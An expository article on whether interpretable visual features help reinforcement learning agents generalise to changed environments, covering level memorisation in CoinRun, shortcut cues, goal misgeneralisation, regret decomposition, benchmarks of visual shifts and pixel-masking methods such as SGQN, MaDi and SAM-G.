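# Interpretable visual features and the generalisation of reinforcement learning agents to new environments

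## What does it mean to base an agent's decisions on interpretable visual features?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated house or a road. Many of these agents receive only images as input. They can become very good at the environment they train in and still fail when the background changes colour or an opponent moves differently. One proposed remedy is to make the agent choose its actions based on interpretable visual features, such as the position of a ball or the distance to the nearest car. A feature is interpretable if a person can state what it means and check that this is correct. Researchers who build such agents usually hope that the agents will perform better in unfamiliar environments and that people will be able to inspect how they make decisions.

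### The learning loop and the two parts of a policy

At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to maximise its cumulative reward, or return (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's policy is the function that turns an observation into an action.

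Much of the research uses old Atari console games. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down, gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. A single image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so Atari agents usually base each decision on the four latest frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers.

Two training methods come up repeatedly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, without using a reward.

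A policy that works from images has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decision part, which turns the features into an action. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write the chosen action as $\pi(\phi(s))$, where $s$ is the image, $\phi$ is the encoder and $\pi$ is the decision part alone. Suppose a distraction $f$ recolours the background without changing the task, so the agent now acts on $\phi(f(s))$. If the encoder gives the same features for both images, so that $\phi(f(s)) = \phi(s)$, the decision part outputs the same action. This is the simplest argument for choosing features with care, but it only requires features that stay constant, whether or not they are interpretable.

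### Interpretable by design, or interpreted after training

In an ordinary deep network, the features are long lists of numbers with no stated meaning. An agent is interpretable by design if its decisions must be computed from interpretable features. Post-hoc interpretation means looking for meaning in the features of an agent that learned without this constraint. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, calls agents that are interpretable by design "intrinsic" and finds no consensus on how to classify the field's methods. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) make nearly the same distinction in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, treating interpretability as a property of a model and explainability as something people do to a model afterwards.

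Someone who designs an agent around "ball position" has fixed the feature's meaning in advance and must check that the object detector measures it, while someone who studies a trained network has to guess what a feature means and then test the guess. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article in the online journal Distill, studies a convolutional network (the standard kind for images) that had learned to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. It identifies combinations of internal activations that respond to coins, saws and enemies in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. The other layers were much harder to interpret.

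An agent can use interpretable features and still not be interpretable as a whole, because a large neural network can combine a list of ball and paddle positions in a way that nobody can follow. Glanois and colleagues therefore discuss interpretable inputs and interpretable decision-making separately. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduces a system called iTRACE, reserves the term "semantic interpretability" for agents that have both. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aim for both with agents they call SCoBots. They train a small neural network on interpretable features, then convert it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about those features.

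### From masked images to named concepts

Interpretable features come in several kinds, which differ mainly in how much of the image they throw away.

A masked image discards the least information. It keeps the pixels that belong to detected objects and blanks out everything else, so the ball and paddles in Pong keep their colours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) also tests a version that fills the box around each object with white, leaving only the objects' positions and sizes.

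Object channels are a stack of binary images, one for each class of object. In Ms. Pac-Man, one image marks the ghosts and another marks the player. The stack keeps each object's class and location but not its individual appearance. It can still be larger than the frame it replaces. Blüml and colleagues needed 6 to 10 hours to train an agent on object channels, compared with 2 to 4 hours on ordinary frames.

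A list of objects can replace the image entirely. SCoBots describe each object by its class, current and previous coordinates, height, width, most common colour and orientation. They then compute relations between objects using a fixed set of human-readable functions, such as distance and speed. In Pong, the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's own paddle is a single number, and it is nearly all the agent needs to play. If the part that chooses actions receives only relations, it loses the absolute positions, although SCoBots can also pass it the original properties.

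Named concepts are the most compressed kind of interpretable visual feature. For example, one feature in iTRACE's navigation agent records whether there is a wall close by on the left, but not the wall's shape, colour or exact distance.

An agent uses such features through a "concept bottleneck", a layer of human-defined concepts through which all information must pass before a decision. One function $g: x \to c$ turns an image $x$ into a short vector of concepts $c$, and another function $f: c \to y$ turns the concepts into the output $y$. Since $f$ never receives the image, the decision cannot depend on anything that $g$ leaves out. SCoBots chain these bottlenecks, going from image to objects, then to relations, and then to an action.

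Each reduction in detail assumes that the task doesn't require the information removed. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that in Ms. Pac-Man it separates the vulnerable ghosts from the dangerous ones. Representing the ghosts as white boxes would make an agent robust to changes in their colour, but would also hide which ones it can safely eat.

### Training environments, test environments and the gap

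A claim that an agent generalises is incomplete unless it specifies which environments the agent generalises from and to. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) supplies the standard formalism, a family of environments that have the same set of actions but differ in a context $c$, such as a random seed or a list of settings. The context stays fixed throughout each episode, and the agent often cannot observe it. The context can determine how the scene looks, where things start, how they move and what earns a reward.

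In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, the context is the seed that produces a level. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels from the same generator. A test is out-of-distribution when its environments differ from the training environments in a way that training did not sample, as when a robot trained in simulation has to work in a real kitchen. Zero-shot generalisation is performance in the test environments with no further learning, though Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to use its memory of the current episode.

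Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ (now the whole policy, encoder included) over a set of contexts $C$. The generalisation gap is then

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the memory of Atari games while they run, and one of its versions of Freeway gives all the cars the same colour. PPO agents trained on the original game scored 31.4 in the original and 24.6 in this version, a drop of 6.8 points.

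A small gap does not always mean that a policy generalises well. A policy that presses buttons at random scores 0 in both versions of Freeway, so its gap is also 0. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. A large gap can also mislead. PPO agents fell from 3,480 points to 0 in a HackAtari version of Donkey Kong without the rolling barrels, but agents trained on that version from the start also scored 0. PPO could not learn that version at all, so the drop is little evidence about generalisation. In Freeway, by contrast, agents trained with single-coloured cars reached 32.7, so the score of 24.6 reflects a real loss.

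### Human-normalised score

A point in Freeway and a point in Donkey Kong are worth very different amounts, so researchers who average over games usually convert the scores first:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A human-normalised score of 0 means play no better than random, and 1 means human level. In HackAtari's test, people averaged 21.7 on the original Freeway, so the PPO agents' score of 31.4 normalises to 31.4 / 21.7, or about 1.45.

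In a changed game, the result depends on which human score goes into the formula. Blüml and colleagues assume that people do equally well in the original and changed versions, though they agree that the correct method would be to test people on both. On that assumption, the agents' score of 24.6 with single-coloured cars becomes 1.13, still above human level. But the people in HackAtari's test averaged 29.3 on that version, and against that average the agents' result drops to 0.84, below human level. The human averages rest on as few as three players, so neither figure is precise. Blüml and colleagues also use a game-normalised score, which needs no human score because it divides an agent's score in the changed game by its score in the original. For these agents it is 0.78.

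### What "a new environment" can mean

Papers that report generalisation to new environments may have any of the following changes in mind.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Layout, rules and goal | All the cars in Freeway turn black |
| Layout | Rules and goal | Ms. Pac-Man starts in an unfamiliar maze |
| Dynamics | Goal, and often the look of the scene | The Pong opponent stands still after returning the ball |
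| Goal or object | The general setting | A robot that learned to move a carrot must move a zucchini |
| The whole task | Only the method for building agents | A system that built a skiing agent now builds a driving agent |

Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogue, 42 vary the starting state, which includes the layout, and 29 vary what the agent observes. Only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics, and one varies the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues say this is because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

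Studies also label the same change differently. HackAtari classifies a new Ms. Pac-Man maze as a change of dynamics, whereas Kirk and colleagues would count it as a change of state. In robotics, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compares existing benchmarks and studies on 17 kinds of change. Two of the benchmarks, FactorWorld and VLABench, have none of the 17 in common, so a robot's success on one would be almost no evidence of how well it would do on the other.

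The last row of the table is the furthest from the usual meaning of generalisation. iTRACE's developers write that it generalises to unseen environments, by which they mean that a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) proposes suitable features for each new game, and the system then trains a new policy on them. This may be very useful, but it is not zero-shot generalisation, and it leaves open whether a trained policy would still work if the scene changed.

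Gao and colleagues classify changes differently from the table, based on whether an expert would have to act differently after the change. A robot can put a carrot on a plate with the same movements under new lighting, but not if the carrot is somewhere else. An encoder that ignores lighting could solve the first problem on its own. For the second, the decision part must also produce the right movements for a position it may never have encountered, and good features do not guarantee that.

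### Three claims about interpretability and generalisation

Three claims connect interpretable features with generalisation, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Interpretable features cause generalisation: a policy that has to decide from them does better in unseen environments than one that decides from raw pixels.
2. Generalisation produces interpretable features: a policy that learns to cope with varied environments develops features that people can read, even if nobody designed it to.
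3. Reading features predicts behaviour: a person who inspects what a policy has learned can tell how it will act in a new setting.

Glanois and colleagues present the first claim, that interpretable inputs can lead to better generalisation, as an expectation. The second comes from *Understanding RL Vision*, which names it the "diversity hypothesis" and calls it "highly unproven". HackAtari gives an early reason for caution about the third. Its developers looked at saliency maps, images that show which pixels most influence a network's output, for agents trained on Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, and they missed the ball once the opponent no longer moved as it had in training.

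## Why do agents trained on raw pixels fail when the environment changes?

An agent trained on raw pixels can use anything in the image that helps it earn reward, including details that exist only in its training environments. The simplest failure is to memorise those environments one by one. OpenAI released the game CoinRun to measure how much agents do this.

### Memorising levels in CoinRun

In each of CoinRun's randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past stationary or moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far end. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. Only the coin gives a reward, and the level ends when the agent collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

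In 2018, researchers usually tested agents in the environments they had trained them in, which hides memorisation. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, published that year, trained nine agents with PPO and tested them all on new levels. Eight had trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while the ninth never saw the same level twice. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, so at roughly 100 steps per attempt, the one with 100 levels would have played each level about 25,000 times.

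In OpenAI's CoinRun game, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, meaning that they did much better on those levels than on new ones. Some overfitting remained even with 16,000 levels. In a simple maze game, a sizeable gap between performance on training mazes and new ones remained after training on 20,000 mazes. OpenAI narrowed the gap in CoinRun with ordinary techniques, such as randomly altering the training images or penalising large network weights. Adding randomness to the environment helped most.

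More levels are a good remedy for memorisation. They do nothing about a misleading cue that is present in every level.

### Two cues that earn the same reward

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but stops doing so when the environment changes. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) built small mazes with such a shortcut. A wall with a locked door separates the agent from its goal, and the agent must fetch a key to get through. In training, the colour of the key and door always matches the door's position: red for north, green for the centre and blue for south.

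One policy could use the door's position. Another could ignore the position and follow a memorised route for each colour. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each maze in which it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and never recovers from taking a wrong route. Over 1,000 mazes, the two policies would receive the following rewards on average.

| Mazes | Policy that uses position | Policy that uses colour |
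|---|---|---|
| Colour always matches position | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colour is random in 20 of the 1,000 | 1,000 | 987 |
| Colour is random in all of them | 1,000 | 333 |

In the first row, the two policies take the same actions in every maze, so they earn the same reward. The algorithm learns only from the reward, so training on a million more mazes of the same kind would not favour position over colour. Which cue the agent uses depends on which one its network learns more easily. In the second row, the rewards differ by 13 points, because a random colour is still right a third of the time. This difference is only 1.3% of the total, but the algorithm can learn from it.

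### Is the encoder or the decision part to blame?

When an agent fails in a new environment, its encoder may be supplying poor features, or its decision part may be misusing good ones. Hüyük and colleagues separate the two with the idea of regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return an agent actually gets. Write $V(\phi, \pi)$ for the expected return of encoder $\phi$ with decision part $\pi$, and $\phi_0$ and $\pi_0$ for the agent's own. Its regret is then

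$$\underbrace{\max_{\phi,\pi} V(\phi,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\phi_0,\pi)}_{\text{recognition regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\pi} V(\phi_0,\pi) - V(\phi_0,\pi_0)}_{\text{decision regret}}.$$

Recognition regret is the return an agent would lose even if the best possible decision part used its features. Decision regret is the rest of the loss. In a three-state example, the best possible return is 4.263. An encoder that outputs a random state 10% of the time lowers the best achievable return to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision part also acts at random 10% of the time, the return falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

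Hüyük and colleagues apply this to generalisation by taking an agent from the training environment, freezing its encoder and retraining only the decision part in the test environment. They count the lost performance this recovers as decision regret, and any further performance they can recover only by also retraining the encoder as recognition regret.

Features can fail by being over-specific or under-specific. Over-specific features contain what the task requires plus irrelevant detail, so the decision part may treat two equivalent situations as different. For example, a self-driving car might encode the make of every car around it and then mishandle a make it has never encountered. Most of the loss in this case is decision regret, because the features still contain the information the task requires. Under-specific features leave out some of that information, often because a shortcut was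 enough in training. No decision part can recover what is missing, so most of the loss is recognition regret.

Hüyük and colleagues produced both failures in their mazes by editing the images before the agent received them. At test time the key and door were always grey, a colour absent from the unedited training images. An agent trained on those images had a regret of 0.911 out of a maximum of 1, of which 0.647 was decision regret. Its features were over-specific, representing each combination of colour and position almost as a separate maze. For a second agent, the researchers hid the real door among false ones of the same colour, so that only the colour was informative. Its regret was 0.837, of which 0.607 was recognition regret. The splits between the two kinds of regret are noisy. A third agent, for which the researchers had painted every key and door grey during training, had no regret.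 Its success depended on the researchers already knowing which information was misleading and removing it.

Shrinking the encoder's output did not have the same effect. As the researchers reduced the number of feature channels from 64, decision regret fell, but the encoder increasingly kept the colour and dropped the position, and total regret did not improve. A narrow bottleneck forces a network to discard information but does not control which information is lost. This supports having people choose the features, as designers of concept bottlenecks do, provided they choose well.

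### Running past the coin

The original CoinRun also contains a shortcut, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

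In what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. "Goal" here refers only to behaviour, not intentions. To meet their formal definition, the agent's movements must be more probable for something maximising a reward than for an arbitrary, unoptimised policy. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random doesn't meet this condition, and they class its problem as a capability failure.

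Unlimited training levels would not have solved the problem, because "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in all of them. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often at test time, and more randomisation reduced the failures further. Agents trained without randomisation still collected the coin somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it had at least a slight influence on them.

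It is also hard to say exactly which shortcut an agent has learned. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But the policy had learned to move right, not to head for the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials that got that far.

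Interpretable features alone would not have prevented this. An agent that received the coin's exact coordinates could still learn to run right, because that would still earn full reward in training. The same applies to the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle. Features can rule out a shortcut only if they leave out the cue it relies on, and a platform game is hard to play without knowing where the level continues.

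### Which cue wins?

When reward does not distinguish between two cues, it would be useful to know in advance which one an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession, for a total of 108 training sequences. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes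 that had never been goals.

The agents' choices were consistent enough that Brown and Young could give each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and use the scores to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Some features affected generalisation much more than others. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not for every agent. One trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' result therefore need not conflict with this one, since an agent's preference depends on the particular colours and shapes as well as on the network.

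Agents that were later trained on a second goal also still favoured features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it even more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

#### Predicting preferences with latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$. It then simulates how training would change them. Each object is a vector $x$ that marks which of four colours and six shapes it has, and its value to the agent is

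$$v(x) = x \cdot Sw,$$

where the matrix $S$ encodes how readily agents learn about each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. In a maze with only the goal $g$, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $1/(1+e^{-v(g)})$. The method raises this probability step by step, as training would, and adds a bonus for randomness of strength $\tau$ so that the agent never becomes perfectly reliable. The value of the goal stops rising at $1/\tau$. If $w$ starts at zero, any other object $x$ ends up with the value

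$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{x \cdot SS^{\top} g}{g \cdot SS^{\top} g}.$$

The fraction measures how similar $x$ is to the goal for the network. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring only 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red ring 47%, which reproduces the switch from shape to colour.

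For a second goal, the simulation starts from the existing $w$ and changes it only enough to bring the new goal's value to $1/\tau$. Old preferences survive because nothing in this process removes them. If the new goal shares a feature with the old one, its value is already fairly high, so little is left to learn about its other feature.

The method uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all agents. Brown and Young expanded the set of agents to 298 by adding irrelevant objects to some of the training mazes. The method predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear-cut pairs, excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well after being fitted only to single-stage ones. However, a variant that ignored training order did almost as well, so the method may not capture the effects of order very precisely. All the evidence comes from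 one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each sequence.

The method predicts how an agent will behave in new settings from the agent's training history and the behaviour of similar agents. It does not examine the inside of the network, so it is an alternative to interpreting the agent's features.

### Which changes in appearance do the most damage?

Mazes with two objects test which cue an agent prefers, but not how well it copes when the whole scene looks different. Most benchmarks for this change several things at once, so it is hard to identify why an agent fails. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a two-dimensional platform game that lets researchers change one aspect of the image without changing the rules, physics or rewards.

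This design permits an exact statement about where any loss comes from. Suppose the game is in state $s$ and the visual settings $\xi$ produce an image $o$ with probability $O_\xi(o \mid s)$. A policy $\pi$ without memory then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running $\pi$ under the settings $\xi$ is equivalent to running $\pi_\xi$ directly on the game's underlying states. A change in appearance can therefore lower the score only by making the agent act differently in situations that are otherwise the same.

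They trained PPO agents on 34 pairs of settings, with ten runs for each pair, and counted an attempt at the level as successful if the agent covered nearly all of the level's length. The averages for each kind of change were as follows.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training settings | Success in changed settings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
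| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the platforms ("layout") | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

Filters and lighting reduced performance the most. Under filters, the agents covered only 11.7% less distance than before, but they rarely finished a level. They finished fewer levels than a policy that holds down "right" and "jump" regardless of the image, which succeeds 59% of the time but earns a far lower return because the game penalises jumping.

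The order of the rows is less reliable than the size of the drops. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, and they warn against treating them as a universal ranking of difficulty. There is also no common scale for comparing a shift in hue with a new background. The averages also combine very different results. Adding characters drawn from 27 different designs had no effect on success, but adding seven shapes identical to the agent reduced it by 92%.

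Agents trained on more varied backgrounds also coped much better when the background changed. Agents trained on a black background almost always failed when it turned purple, lime or indigo, with a 98.9% drop in performance. After training on red, green and blue backgrounds, the drop on those same colours was 18.8%. Agents trained with one picture as the background lost 9.6% when it changed to another, and those trained with three pictures lost nothing.

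### A bound on the generalisation gap

Lyu and colleagues approach the problem mathematically. They ask how far an agent's return can change when a distraction $f$ alters every image and the environment itself also changes slightly. Their main result is an upper bound that holds with high probability:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\Big[\,L_r L_\pi\,\varrho \;+\; \lambda\Big(\nu^t\epsilon + \zeta\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\nu^k\Big)\Big] \;+\; \text{sampling error}.$$

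Here $\zeta$ is the largest difference in dynamics between the two environments, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $T+1$ is the number of steps in an episode. The constants $\lambda$ and $\nu$ measure how strongly small differences affect rewards and later states. The sampling error shrinks as the number of training episodes grows.

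The term that Lyu and colleagues single out is the one containing $\varrho$, the largest distance between the features of an original image and those of its distracted version:

$$\lVert \phi(f(s)) - \phi(s) \rVert \le \varrho \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The bound multiplies the shift in features, $\varrho$, by $L_\pi$, the most that the action can change per unit of change in the features, and by $L_r$, the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the action. It then sums this product over the episode, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the weights sum to almost exactly 100, so even a small shift in features could in principle cause a large loss of reward. Lyu and colleagues focus on $\varrho$ because a designer can control it, whereas differences in dynamics and starting states belong to the environment. The relocated coin in CoinRun is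 a change the designer can't control, since it alters the starting state as well as the picture.

Lyu and colleagues compared six methods on simulated control tasks with recoloured bodies or videos playing in the background. The methods known to generalise well mostly had smaller shifts in their features. In one task, however, the features of a weak method called DrQ shifted less than those of two stronger methods, while its actions often changed more. They attribute this to a large $L_\pi$, and conclude that the change in actions is the better measure for comparing methods.

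Lyu and colleagues say that the gap can be small only if the feature distance is small, but their upper bound shows only that a small distance limits the gap. The gap could also be small when the distance is large. The proof also assumes that the environment responds smoothly to small changes, which fits poorly with a game where touching an obstacle by one pixel means death. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would have a $\varrho$ of zero but be useless for playing, which is why they also call for good performance in training.

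The bound does not require interpretable features, but one remedy Lyu and colleagues propose uses a model that can pick out objects. The model removes distractions from the image before the encoder receives it.

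## Does hiding irrelevant pixels help an agent in a changed scene?

Removing distractions from an image before the encoder receives it, as Lyu and colleagues suggest, is a form of masking. A mask $m$ has one number for each pixel, 1 to keep the pixel and 0 to hide it. The agent receives $s \odot m$, which multiplies each pixel of the image $s$ by its number in the mask. Suppose a distraction $f$ changes only hidden pixels, and the mask is the same before and after. Then

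$$f(s) \odot m = s \odot m,$$

so the feature shift $\varrho$ is zero and the agent acts exactly as it would have in the original scene.

The mask has to pick out the right pixels in an unfamiliar scene without hiding any that the agent needs. Most of the research concerns how to find the right pixels, but hiding something that matters can be just as damaging.

### The DMControl Generalization Benchmark

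Researchers often test masking methods on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, a set of simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk, swinging a pole upright or catching a ball in a cup. An agent trains against one plain background, typically for 500,000 steps, and then performs the same task without further training in a scene that looks different. Some settings change only the colours. In the "video easy" setting, one of ten videos plays in the background while the ground stays visible. In "video hard", the background is one of 100 videos, and the ground and shadows disappear. The maximum return is 1,000 in every task.

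The physics and rewards never change, so the benchmark measures robustness to appearance changes and nothing else.

### Masks that come from the agent itself

One way to find the important pixels is to measure how strongly each one affects the agent. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduced SGQN, a method that adds two objectives to an agent's training. SGQN is built on soft actor-critic (SAC), which, like PPO, trains a critic alongside the policy. SAC's critic, $Q(\phi(s), a)$, rates each possible action $a$ for the image $s$.

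SGQN calculates how much the critic's estimate would respond to a small change in each pixel, which gives a saliency map. It then turns the map into a mask $m$ by keeping only the most influential pixels, often the top 2% to 5%. In an 84-by-84 image, that is roughly 140 to 350 pixels out of 7,056. A consistency loss compares the critic's estimates with and without the mask:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(\phi(s),a) - Q(\phi(s \odot m),a)\big)^2\Big].$$

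If the critic estimates 80 from the whole image and 65 from the masked one, the loss is 225. SGQN adds a multiple of $L_C$ to the critic's usual error, which trains the critic to give nearly the same estimate when the rest of the image is black.

The other objective trains the encoder to keep track of where the important pixels are:

$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{BCE}\big(D(\phi(\tilde{s}),a),\; m\big)\Big].$$

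Here $\tilde{s}$ is the same image blended with a random photograph, and $D$ is a decoder that predicts the mask from the features. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual masks. The decoder can predict the mask well only if the encoder preserves the relevant information despite the photograph.

Bertoin and colleagues tested each objective separately on five tasks, with the following average returns.

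| Agent | Training background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN, with both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Adding the consistency loss to an agent that already had mask prediction made no difference on the training background but doubled the return on video hard, from 375 to 747. This is good evidence that relying on fewer pixels helps generalisation in particular. SGQN outperformed plain SAC partly because SAC had not learned the tasks very well even on the original background.

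SGQN is somewhat circular. If its critic relies on a shortcut, the shortcut will have high saliency, and the consistency loss will then strengthen that reliance. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the early saliency maps are reasonably good.

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) trains a small separate network, the Masker, to produce the mask. It has three convolutional layers and adds about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the total. For each pixel, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that dims the pixel, so the agent acts on $\phi(s \odot M(s))$. The Masker learns only from the critic's ordinary error.

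If the Masker hides a relevant pixel, the critic's estimates get worse, and training pushes the Masker to reveal it. Training pushes the Masker less strongly to hide irrelevant pixels, because a background that never changes does not make the critic's estimates worse. Grooten and colleagues therefore use each training image twice, once unaltered and once blended half-and-half with a random photograph. The same situation then appears with different backgrounds but has the same value, so the critic's estimates improve if the Masker darkens the background.

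The photographs were essential. On video hard, MaDi averaged 664 over six tasks, compared with 481 for SVEA, which uses the same photographs but has no Masker. Without the photographs, adding a Masker to SAC only raised the average from 175 to 183. Nobody has to label the relevant pixels to train the Masker, but that is the only sense in which Grooten and colleagues are right that "the reward alone is enough". The Masker also made little difference on video easy, where MaDi averaged 863 and SVEA averaged 845.

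Experiments by Grooten and colleagues also cast some doubt on the size of SGQN's advantage. On the five video-easy tasks that both studies include, Bertoin and colleagues reported averages of 906 for SGQN and 836 for SVEA. When Grooten and colleagues ran both methods, SGQN averaged 741 and SVEA 820. They point out that SGQN is sensitive to the fraction of pixels it keeps, which may explain part of the difference.

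Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to point its camera at a red circle on a monitor, then played videos behind the circle. Near the end of each attempt, the average rewards per step were as follows.

| Agent | Plain screen | Videos playing | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 77% |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 | 60% |
| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 | 62% |

MaDi did best both with the videos playing and on the plain screen. Compared with SVEA, the Masker improved the robot's overall performance but did not reduce the share of reward lost to the distraction.

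### Masks from a segmentation model or a depth camera

The Masker computes its mask from the same image that contains the distraction, so an unfamiliar background can corrupt the mask. Other methods base the mask on something that changes less than the colours do.

Wang, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model*, use a model that had already learned to outline objects from 11 million labelled images. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) needs a prompt, such as a point on the object that a user wants it to outline. Their system, SAM-G, produces these points automatically:

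1. A person supplies one training image, a mask of the objects that matter and three points on each object. This happens once per task.
2. Two pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and SAM's own, represent each location in the image as a vector. SAM-G stores the vectors at the chosen points, plus one that summarises the whole masked region.
3. In each new frame, SAM-G looks for the locations whose vectors are most similar to the stored ones. These become prompts that mark the object. The location least similar to the summary vector becomes a prompt that marks the background.
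4. SAM outlines the object from these points, then refines the outline twice with extra background points.
5. The agent receives the frame with everything outside the outline removed, both in training and in testing.

DrQ-v2, an agent with little protection against new backgrounds, averaged 66 on video hard over eight tasks. With SAM-G, it averaged 770, not far below its 818 on video easy. SAM-G also improved PIE-G, which already had a pretrained encoder, from 534 to 730 on video hard.

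The agent's robustness depends on the model that finds its objects. When Wang and colleagues replaced SAM with Mask R-CNN, an older detector, the average return on four video-hard tasks fell from 830 to 87. Removing DINOv2 reduced it to 589. SAM-G also runs more slowly than PIE-G or SVEA, and it has an advantage over them because a person has told it which objects matter.

A depth camera offers a different kind of stability, since repainting a wall does not change how far away it is. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, compute the mask from the depth image $s^D$ and apply it to the colour image $s^{\text{RGB}}$:

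$$s^{\text{masked}} = s^{\text{RGB}} \odot M(s^D).$$

As in MaDi, the critic's error trains the network that makes the mask. But the random colour changes used in training don't affect the depth image, so the original image and its altered copy share one mask. The network's final layer can also output exactly 0, which removes a pixel completely, whereas the Masker in MaDi can only make it very dark.

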